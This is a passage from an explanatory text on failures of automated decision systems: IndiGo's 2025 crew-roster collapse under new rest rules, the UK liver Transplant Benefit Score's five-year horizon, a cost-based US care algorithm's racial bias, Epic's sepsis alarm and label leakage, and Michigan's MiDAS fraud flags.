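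### IndiGo's rosters and the new rest rules

IndiGo is India's largest airline, with 66% of the domestic market according to The Week's *20 years of IndiGo* (2026). Its trouble in December 2025 began with new Indian rules to reduce pilot fatigue, which tightened the limits on duty hours and night flying and required longer rest. The Wire (2026) reports that the regulator announced the rules in early 2024, so airlines had well over a year to prepare. The rules took effect in two phases, on 1 July and 1 November 2025. In *Statement Regarding Operational Disruption in the services of Indigo*, the civil aviation minister, Naidu (2025), told parliament that IndiGo had assured the government it would comply and was ready for its winter schedule.

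Between 3 and 5 December, IndiGo cancelled 2,507 flights and delayed 1,852, affecting more than 300,000 passengers. The rules alone do not explain the disruption well, because India's other airlines faced the same rules and, according to the minister, were operating smoothly.

A four-member committee of the regulator, the Directorate General of Civil Aviation (DGCA), blamed IndiGo's flight disruptions on "over-optimisation of operations", poor preparation for the rules, weak software support and management failures. According to *IndiGo flight disruptions* (Sharma, 2026), the committee found that IndiGo had designed its rosters to maximise duty periods, with more deadheading, more swapping of aircraft between flights and very little margin for recovery. The Tribune quotes the committee as saying that a focus on maximising the use of crews and aircraft had "significantly reduced roster buffer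 margins". If a roster uses nearly every permitted hour, lowering the limit makes many duties illegal at once, and few spare pilots are available to take them over.

The published findings do not identify the software or explain what was wrong with it. "Over-optimisation" could refer to a solver's output, a management policy that the solver implemented, or both. The case is therefore better evidence about thin buffers than about a faulty optimiser. The full report might clarify this, but it was confidential when the committee submitted it on 26 December 2025, according to Patel's *DGCA committee submits report on IndiGo flight disruption in early December*. The regulator issued a press note in January 2026 but does not appear to have published the full report since.

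National Herald's *IndiGo* relays a report, based on unnamed sources, that some members of parliament suspected the disruption was not a planning error and asked whether the airline was using it to press for exemptions from the rules. The regulator's published findings describe bad planning.

The DGCA fined IndiGo 222 million rupees (about $2.5 million), most of it for 68 days of non-compliance with the new rules, charged at 3 million rupees a day. The airline must also provide a bank guarantee of 500 million rupees, which the regulator will release in stages as it verifies reforms, according to parent company InterGlobe Aviation's *Disclosure under Regulation 30 of SEBI (Listing Obligations and Disclosure Requirements) Regulations* (2026). The regulator ordered IndiGo to remove the head of its operations control centre from operational duties. The chief executive has since left.

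In a later competition case, IndiGo called the disruption a "one-off event" arising from partly unforeseen circumstances and said the DGCA had reached the same conclusion, according to the Competition Commission of India's *Notice Inviting Public Comments on the Commitment Application* (2026). That account is hard to reconcile with the DGCA's published findings, in which it blamed the airline's planning and oversight.

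### Why a little slack matters so much

A simple queue shows the problem with running close to capacity. In this example, one crew scheduler handles requests in the order they arrive. They arrive at random, and the time each one takes also varies randomly around an average, the *service time*. The scheduler's *utilisation*, ρ, is the share of time spent busy, and *L* is the average number of requests in hand.

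A new request waits for the *L* requests ahead of it, which takes *L* service times on average, and then needs one more service time itself. (The standard version of the model assumes that a half-finished request takes as long to complete, on average, as a fresh one.) Each request therefore spends *L* + 1 service times in the system. During one service time, ρ new requests arrive on average, so the number in hand is

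*L* = ρ(*L* + 1), which gives *L* = ρ/(1 − ρ)

The average wait is 4 service times at 80% utilisation and 19 at 95%. The busier scheduler does about 19% more work, but requests wait nearly five times as long.

The same formula gives the effect of a drop in capacity, such as when pilots must rest more. The table assumes that capacity falls by 5% and the workload stays the same.

| Utilisation before the loss | Average wait before | Average wait after |
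|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 service times | 5.3 service times |
| 90% | 9 service times | 18 service times |
| 95% | 19 service times | Grows without limit |

In the last row, work arrives as fast as the scheduler can finish it, leaving no time to clear a backlog. By Christmas, work was probably arriving faster than Southwest's schedulers could finish it. Cutting the schedule by two-thirds helped because new problems then arrived more slowly.

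These numbers are not estimates for either airline. The model is too pessimistic in some respects, because a real airline has a pool of many crews, which shortens waits at the same level of utilisation. Its flights also follow a timetable instead of arriving at random, and it can cancel some of them. The model is too optimistic in other respects, because a storm disrupts hundreds of flights together and a spare crew in the wrong city is little use. Crews also use up their legal hours while they wait, so a backlog reduces the capacity to clear it. Murray's union estimated that more than 1,000 Southwest pilots were on duty for over 15 hours during the disruption, and more of them reported being too tired to fly.

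## Scores that ration donor livers and extra medical care

Southwest's and IndiGo's plans broke down when the weather or the rules changed. A score that ranks patients can work exactly as specified and still fail in steady conditions if it predicts the wrong thing or counts too short a period. Two medical scores have failed this way. The UK's Transplant Benefit Score ranks patients for donor livers by how much longer they would live with a transplant, but counts only the first five years. A commercial algorithm in the United States picked patients for extra care by predicting how much their care would cost.

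### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

Before 2018, the UK offered livers to transplant centres by geographical zone, and each centre chose among its own patients according to need. In 2013 a working group began looking for a system that would minimise deaths on the waiting list and maximise survival from the day a patient joined it. *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a policy of the public body NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), records that the group recommended ranking patients by *transplant benefit*. This is the difference between a patient's expected survival with a particular liver and without a transplant. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes simulations that compared this with ranking by need alone or by survival after transplant alone. In the simulations, ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gave the most years of life.

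The score uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood results, and six about the donor. Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, describe two statistical models fitted to national transplant records. One estimates the chance that the patient will be alive at each later date with the transplant, and the other estimates the same chance without it. Each set of chances forms a falling curve. The area under a curve up to a given date is the average number of days the patient will live before that date, so the score is

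*score = area under the "with transplant" curve − area under the "without transplant" curve, both up to five years*

The highest possible score is about 1,826 days, for a patient who would die at once without the liver and would certainly live five years with it.

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer, and if the transplant centre declines it, the offer passes to the next patient. But the score does not decide who gets every liver. The most urgent cases come first. Of the livers that then reach the ordinary adult list, a random tenth go to patients whose conditions the score does not suit, in order of waiting time. Livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped go to a local centre, whose doctors choose the recipient. NHSBT's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 liver transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. Excluding the first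 wave of Covid-19, when NHSBT suspended the ranking, 2,389 livers went to patients the score had ranked.

### What the five-year limit leaves out

The developers chose five years because data for that period "were readily available" and longer follow-up was not. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote this explanation in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* and argue that the limit works against the young. In the table's invented example, two patients compete for one liver. The younger one's disease is slow but eventually fatal, and the older one is likely to die within a few years. Each pair of figures shows the average number of years the patient would live within the period with and without the transplant.

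| Period counted | Younger patient, with and without | Younger patient's gain | Older patient, with and without | Older patient's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.8 and 4.5 | 0.3 | 4.6 and 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 years | 9.2 and 7.0 | 2.2 | 8.2 and 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 20 years | 17.0 and 8.5 | 8.5 | 11.2 and 3.0 | 8.2 |
| Whole life | 30.0 and 9.0 | 21.0 | 12.0 and 3.0 | 9.0 |

Over five years, the older patient gains 2.0 years and the younger one 0.3, so the older patient gets the liver. Over a lifetime, the younger patient would gain 12 years more than the older one. The younger patient ranks higher only when the limit reaches about 20 years, so doubling it to ten years would not help the younger patient in this example.

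The limit also makes the post-transplant half of the calculation nearly irrelevant. About 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so that figure averages around 4.5 years for almost everyone. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures how soon people would die without a transplant. They note that this is ironic, because modelling survival after the transplant was supposed to be the main reason for replacing the old system.

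A patient group had warned in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that "Capping survival at five years in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients".

### How large the age gap is

Attia and colleagues measured the effect of age in a 2024 study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity*. They calculated scores by combining synthetic data with the ages and blood results of people assessed at Edinburgh's transplant unit between 2002 and 2023. Of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete data and were ill enough to join the waiting list. The table compares two age groups. UKELD is a British measure of liver disease severity based on blood tests, and patients normally need a score of at least 49 to join the list.

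| Median | Ages 25–49 | Ages 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant, within five years | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The groups were equally ill by UKELD and by two measures used abroad, but the older group's median score was nearly twice as high. Almost all the gap came from differences in predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients with a UKELD below 49 could score high enough to make an offer likely, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

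Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the Financial Times in 2023 that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures suggest that this is very hard for many of them but possible for some. Those figures come from modelling at one centre and do not count actual offers.

It is also unclear how much of the gap is real. Older people may well die sooner at the same UKELD, but waiting-list records are poor evidence of how much sooner. Once a patient receives a liver, nobody can observe how long that person would have lived without one. Centres used to favour patients in greatest need, so this information is missing for many who would have died soonest. If centres selected older and younger patients differently, the model's estimate of the effect of age will be wrong. Attia and colleagues warn that such biases and the short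 follow-up may make the predictions inaccurate.

In the scheme's favour, the same study found that after 2018 more livers went to older patients and fewer to younger ones, and death rates became equal across age groups. Under the old system, older patients had probably been dying more often than younger ones.

### Patients with liver cancer

The fault that affected cancer patients was easier to identify. In a 2023 letter to *The Lancet*, Attia and colleagues showed that, with everything else unchanged, recording a patient as having liver cancer lengthened their predicted survival without a transplant. A longer predicted survival without a transplant lowers the score. Cancer patients rarely received livers through the scheme in its first three years, excluding the Covid-19 suspension.

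The score used separate models for people with and without cancer, fitted to different sets of records. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in those records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. Each model could then look reasonable on its own, and the fault would appear only when someone ran the same patient through both. One way to prevent this is to fit a single model to both groups, as *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* did for its own benefit scores.

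Some specialists thought the low priority had a medical basis. According to a reader's comment under the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, Raj and colleagues argued in a reply in *The Lancet* that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after early transplants because the cancer returns. That could justify a lower score for some patients, but the argument is partly about survival after a transplant, and the critics objected to the predictions for patients still waiting.

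NHSBT updated the models' estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed the matter, it removed the effect of being a hospital inpatient from the model for people without cancer. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (April 2025), a joint statement, seven patient organisations were still asking whether the change for cancer patients had worked.

### Deaths on the list and the review of the score

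NHSBT's public page *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's aims as more years of life from the available livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. NHSBT tracks how many adults die or become too ill for a transplant after joining the list. In the three years of patients it tracked from before the scheme, 10% to 11% did so within a year of joining. Since then, the figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Within two years of joining, the range was 12% to 14% before the scheme and 9% to 14% after.

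These figures suggest fewer deaths in some years but not in all. The patient organisations accept that the scheme has reduced deaths. The score may not be the only cause, because in 2018 the UK also replaced its regional lists with a national one, which let livers reach very ill patients in areas that had been short of them.

An overall death rate also reveals little about who waits longest. Primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease of the bile ducts, usually appears in people's twenties or thirties. In 2022 patients with PSC told the charity PSC Support about very long waits, but the scheme's monitoring committee had raised no concern about them, according to the charity's *Share your view on how livers are offered*. One patient in the joint statement waited more than three years and was too ill to work by the second year, a loss that neither the death rate nor a score measured in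 days of life captures.

Some patients have received a transplant another way, because doctors can choose who receives the livers that NHSBT still allocates locally. PSC Support calls these livers a lifeline for its members. But according to NHSBT's policy, they carry about twice the risk of failure, so younger patients who rely on this route may have to accept a higher risk.

In September 2019 an untested software change altered the number of patients who appeared in the ranking, and NHSBT removed the change after only eight days. The five-year limit has lasted much longer. The software change broke the specification, but the limit was part of it, so checking the software against the specification would never have exposed the limit as a fault.

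A formal review of the scheme has now recommended a different approach. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response to the September 2025 draft, welcomes its main proposals:

- a score based on need, including quality of life and more clinical factors than UKELD
- no use of age as an unadjusted variable
- a tool that lets people calculate their own priority
- an appeals process, to begin immediately

The charity also complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. In December 2025, Manas announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* (2025) that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Mumford heads NHSBT's transplant statistics. Rowe, who is now helping to replace the score, co-wrote the critics' second letter to *The Lancet*, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Stutchfield, Attia and colleagues, 2023). In November,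 statisticians were examining the likely effects of the recommendations, according to NHSBT's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025). In July 2026, NHSBT's public page still described the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use.

### Predicting costs to find the sick

American health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex illnesses, and many use commercial software to choose whom to enrol. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large hospital. The software predicted the cost of each patient's care, and the hospital automatically put forward the 3% with the highest predicted costs for the programme.

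Cost is a convenient proxy for need because insurance claims record it for every patient and sick people generally cost more. But American health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. A model trained on costs therefore gives Black patients lower scores, even if, like this one, it does not use race as an input.

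To use invented figures, suppose a health system spends $3,000 a year for each chronic condition a White patient has and $2,400 for each one a Black patient has. If the programme admits anyone with a predicted cost of $12,000 or more, then even with perfect predictions a White patient needs four conditions to qualify and a Black patient needs five.

The hospital's records showed the same pattern. Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have similar costs, so the software predicted costs, as intended, about equally well for both groups. But the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the threshold for automatic enrolment they had about 26% more chronic conditions, and they had more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure.

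Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They calculated this by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The estimate measures the size of the disparity, not the effect of retraining the model. When they trained one model to predict cost and another to predict the number of active chronic conditions, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group with the first and 26.7% with the second. Using a better label therefore narrowed the gap a great deal but probably left part of it.

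The researchers also took their findings to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they tested a score that combined predictions of health and cost. Among patients with equal scores, it reduced the excess of chronic conditions in Black patients by 84%. This test used existing records, so it does not show how many more patients received help.

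### Changing the label and changing the time horizon

In the American case, the data already contained a better label. Developers could retrain the model within weeks to predict next year's illnesses instead of next year's costs. But a condition enters the records only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people who have trouble seeing a doctor may look healthier than they are on this measure too.

Lengthening the liver score's time horizon is harder. PSC Support points out that more data exist now than when the scheme began, which would allow some extension. But nobody can yet observe how patients transplanted with today's methods will fare over 20 years, so a lifetime score would have to extrapolate. Its larger errors would worsen the optimiser's curse, and simulations of it could mislead in the same way as those of refugee placement.

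Narayanan and colleagues suggest two other ways to reduce the age gap, though they dislike the second. The first is a constraint that keeps the ages of recipients roughly in line with what society thinks fair. The second is to remove age from the inputs. This is easy to explain to the public, but removing a sensitive input is usually ineffective, and the remaining inputs can carry much of the same information.

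A model that predicted its target perfectly would make no statistical errors, so any faults left would come from choices about values. Such a model would not predict longer survival for a patient because they had cancer, so that fault was a statistical error. But the older patient in the invented example would still outrank the younger one, and the cost model would still pass over Black patients. More accurate predictions cannot fix those problems, because the designers chose the wrong target or counted only part of the right one. The age gap that Attia and colleagues found may contain both kinds of fault, since the model may overstate how soon older patients would die, and the five-year limit leaves out what younger patients would gain after that.

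Hardly anyone who saw the result in the American case would defend it, because the programme was meant for people who were sick rather than people whose care was expensive. With livers, people can reasonably disagree about who should come first, even with perfect predictions of how long each patient would live. The younger patient in the example would gain 21 years and the older one nine, but the older one will probably die within a few years without a transplant, while the younger one can probably wait for another liver. Giving the first liver to the older patient could therefore save both, but only if the younger patient gets an offer before becoming desperately ill. The UKELD figures from Edinburgh suggest that many would not.

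Each alternative disadvantages some patients. Counting lifetime gains would often put older patients last. Adjusting years of life for their quality, as some health bodies do, can lower the priority of disabled people. A score based on need avoids comparing how many years people would gain, but it may give livers to patients who will not survive long with them. *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* notes that the need-based score used in the Eurotransplant countries does not account for deaths after the transplant. Narayanan and colleagues do not reject the aim of maximising years of life, but they argue that a country should adopt it through a democratic process, not because it is easy to calculate.

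## A hospital sepsis alarm

The American cost model failed because it predicted the wrong thing. A sepsis alarm predicts something doctors want to know, but even a correct prediction is of little use if they have already noticed the illness.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) estimates that sepsis accounts for 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, and cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. Early signs such as fever and a fast pulse also occur in many milder illnesses, so software that checks every patient's record day and night might spot cases that busy staff miss.

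More than half of US hospitals use Epic Systems' software for patient records. Epic released a sepsis alarm in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model gives a fixed weight to each fact it uses from a patient's record and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

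The alarm came with Epic's records system, which the hospitals already had, and it spread quickly. By 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, were using it. Epic gave its customers the alarm's formula and accuracy figures, but outside researchers had published little about how well it worked.

### The test in Michigan

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers led by Andrew Wong published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the first independent validation of Epic's model. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at the university's own hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Epic had not used Michigan's patients to build the model, so this was an external validation. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations (6.6%). The table gives the results at a threshold of 6.

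| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Chance that a random hospitalisation with sepsis scores higher than a random one without (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | Share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert | 33% |
| Specificity | Share of hospitalisations without sepsis that trigger no alert | 83% |
| Alert rate | Share of all hospitalisations that trigger an alert | 18% |
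| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that are correct | 12% |

Epic's own figures for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) were between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

The share of correct alerts follows from three of the other numbers:

*correct share = prevalence × sensitivity ÷ alert rate = 0.066 × 0.33 ÷ 0.181 = 0.12*

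About 66 in every 1,000 hospitalisations involved sepsis. The alarm caught 22 of these and missed 44. It went off in 181 hospitalisations, so 159 of the alerts were false. The chance of sepsis was 6.6% overall, 12% with an alert and about 5% without one. False alerts are a problem for any alarm that detects an uncommon condition. Even one that caught 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged only 10% of other patients would be wrong nearly two times in three when it went off.

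Michigan's result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and reported an average AUROC of 0.65, although results varied widely between hospitals. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) evaluated the model in two county emergency departments in Texas and found that its sensitivity was 14.7% and fewer than 8% of its alerts were correct.

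Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" and skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first. It told Jercich (*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*) that a low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients, while ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. But Michigan's hospitals had adopted the threshold of 6, and a higher one would have missed more cases. The AUROC is calculated across all thresholds, so choosing another could not have improved it, though refitting the model's weights to Michigan's patients might have.

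The company also said the alarm would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. This number comes from the study, in which 183 of the 843 patients the alarm caught had not received antibiotics promptly. Such an alarm is meant to help these patients, but to reach them, staff would have had to respond to alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, about 38 for each of the 183.

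### Why the developer's figures did not hold

Part of the gap comes from how sepsis is defined. No single test confirms it, and Epic had relied on billing codes. The study's senior author said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that a definition based on billing codes alone was imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Dutta and colleagues later tested a newer version of the model against three standard definitions. In the same 198,494 hospital visits, there were 2,366 cases of sepsis under one definition and 5,832 under another. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on the definition.

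The patients also differed, which is a form of distribution shift. In *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, Malcom describes a 2023 study of nine hospitals in which the original model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Hospitals with many very sick patients have the most use for an alarm, but abnormal test results are common among those patients, so the results are less useful for identifying which of them have sepsis.

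A third explanation is that the model was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. Its inputs included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00, the score crosses the threshold at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis at 2:55. A standard evaluation counts this as 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alarm. Researchers call this *label leakage*, because information about the answer has leaked into the inputs.

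*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a sign of poor blood flow) before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The researchers evaluated the same model three times, each time counting only the scores up to a different point.

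| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before that point and before any of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, an alert was correct 5% of the time. That is about the same as the share of all hospitalisations that involved sepsis, so the alerts were about as accurate as guessing.

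Leakage may not account for the whole drop, because hospitals have less information about a patient early in a stay. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and used facts such as vital signs and age. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but Epic's fell further. Early prediction is hard for any model, and Epic's reliance on doctors' actions probably made it look better than it was.

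These results are hard to reconcile with Epic's statement to TechTarget that the model could identify patients up to four hours before clinicians did. That may have happened in some cases, but the median warning time in the Texas emergency departments was zero minutes.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaces the fixed weights with a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside the original model on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, including Michigan's.

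| Range across the four systems | Original model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Correct alerts, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The revised model did better at every site and at every threshold. This time, Epic's own AUROC figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were in line with the independent ones. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

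Dutta and colleagues also found little or no drop in performance in most of their tests of predictions made before treatment. For two of their three definitions of sepsis, this is partly because cultures and antibiotics help set the official time of onset, so most scores from before onset also come from before those orders. The third definition does not depend on treatment, so the small drop under it is better evidence that the revised model relies less on doctors' suspicions. However, under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when only scores from before the first lactate test counted.

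The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also varied between hospitals. It was 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many patients or send its staff too many alerts. The model is also unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began in that hour without a blood count, and Wong and colleagues had to exclude them.

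In 2026 Epic told the reporter Vaidya that a meta-analysis of its tools drew largely on studies of first-generation models. The company said the paper's main finding, that such tools benefit from local testing and customisation, was consistent with its guidance to customers. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised sepsis model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

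### Alert fatigue

People who receive many false alerts tend to start ignoring alerts, including correct ones, which is called *alert fatigue*. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic alarm's alerts in 2023, and attributes this to both workload and the model.

The usual way of measuring accuracy understates how many false alerts staff see. It counts only each patient's highest score, although the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with an hourly one at three hospitals near Boston, using the revised model without local retraining. With one score per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and there were six false alerts for every correct one.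 When the researchers instead checked every hour whether a recent high score was followed by sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every correct one.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the first method overstates the model's performance. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alert because they typically stayed less than five hours, compared with nearly seven days for those with sepsis. For patients with sepsis, the method also discards any alerts that came too early to count. But the hourly method also relies on arbitrary choices, such as the eight-hour window. Other teams that evaluated individual scores from locally trained versions found AUROCs of 0.75 or more for sepsis in the next few hours.

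Many hospitals silence an alert for several hours after it first goes off. Wong and colleagues calculated that an eight-hour silence would greatly reduce the number of alerts but would not make them more accurate. In Tuttle's data, the same rule reduced the AUROC to 0.53. A false alert early in a stay can silence the alarm just as the patient is becoming septic, so muting alerts to protect staff's attention may also suppress some useful warnings.

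### Whether patients do better

An accuracy study compares scores with diagnoses. It does not measure whether staff respond to alerts, whether they treat patients sooner as a result, or whether earlier treatment saves lives. It also does not measure harm from false alerts, such as unnecessary antibiotics or time taken from other patients. Accuracy results therefore do not prove that Epic's original model, which performed poorly, led to deaths or that the revised model, which performed better, saves lives.

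The timing of a correct alert is hard to judge from accuracy data. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis that many models, including Epic's revised one, learn to predict. At the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the median alert came between two and ten hours before that point. Some early warnings might come too late to change anything, although clinicians may spot sepsis more readily in a written summary than on a busy ward.

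A live alarm can also affect its own accuracy figures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged this risk but found that sepsis rates had not changed after the revised model was introduced. Dutta's and Tuttle's teams avoided the problem by running the model without showing staff the scores.

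The most favourable outcome study of Epic's alarm, by Cull and colleagues in 2023, found 44% lower odds of death among hospital patients with sepsis after alerts began. Dutta and colleagues warn that this may overstate the benefit, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases. For example, if a hospital with 100 recorded cases and 20 deaths also starts recording 50 mild cases, one of them fatal, its death rate falls from 20% to 14% without anyone being saved. Epic has also cited a 4% reduction in mortality in a sample of 11,500 patients, according to Healthcare Innovation.

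The evidence for other sepsis alarms is more encouraging. NIHR ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* describes an evaluation of an alarm in London hospitals that found a 14% relative reduction in deaths among flagged patients, who were also more likely to get antibiotics within an hour. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites an analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. But few studies measure outcomes. Only three of the 11 reviewed in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* did.

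One of those three was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients in the alarm group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the other group. A similar trial could test Epic's model. Because the model can run without showing alerts, a hospital group could switch the alerts on at randomly chosen sites and leave them off at the others. Comparing deaths among all patients, whether or not they were diagnosed with sepsis, would prevent changes in diagnosis from distorting the result.

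## Benefit fraud flags in Michigan and the United Kingdom

A false fraud flag can lead a benefits agency to stop a family's income, whereas a false sepsis alert mostly wastes hospital staff's time. Agencies look for fraud by *data matching*, in which a computer compares claimants' records with another source, such as employers' wage reports or airline passenger lists, and flags people whose records disagree. The claimant may have lied or made a mistake, but the other source may also be wrong, incomplete or about a different period. A mismatch becomes an accusation when the agency assumes the claimant is at fault and leaves them to prove otherwise.

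### Why most flags can be wrong

Like sepsis alerts, fraud flags can be mostly wrong because they are meant to detect something uncommon. In an invented example, an agency pays 1,000,000 claimants, of whom 0.5% are ineligible. Its program flags 90% of the ineligible claimants and 2% of the eligible ones.

- Correct flags: 5,000 × 90% = 4,500
- Wrong flags: 995,000 × 2% = 19,900

Only 18% of the flags are correct. The agency can write to everyone it has flagged, but a missing reply does not reliably show that someone is ineligible. Suppose 90% of the ineligible people do not reply, and neither do 30% of the eligible ones, perhaps because they have moved house. That leaves 4,050 ineligible and 5,970 eligible people who have not replied. If the agency penalises all of them, about 60% of the people it penalises are eligible, even though ineligible people are three times as likely not to reply.

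Checking a second set of records before writing to anyone can greatly reduce the number of wrong flags. If employment records clear 80% of the wrong flags and 5% of the correct ones, 3,980 wrong flags and 4,275 correct ones remain.

### How MiDAS turned a mismatch into fraud

After the 2008 recession, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government billions of dollars, and state auditors found that it might have missed millions in overpayments. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes this as the background to the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began handling claims in October 2013.

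The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, a preliminary ruling in a lawsuit by five claimants, explains how the system worked. MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency wrote and a contractor, FAST Enterprises, coded. A fraud case could go through these steps:

1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between the wages an employer had reported and the claimant's record.
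2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire by post or through an online account. People had 14 days to reply on paper and 10 days online.
3. If no reply came in time, the rules required a finding of deliberate fraud. Some multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said the error was unintentional.
4. The agency demanded the overpaid money plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
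5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days or pay, the agency took tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

MiDAS could not determine whether anyone had intended to mislead the agency. The agency's old questionnaire included a warning that failing to reply would lead to a fraud finding, but the new one did not.

Many of the people who were accused of fraud had stopped claiming benefits long before. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and a year later, because she had not replied, it found that she had committed fraud. It demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo said she had not seen the questionnaire, though she admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming.

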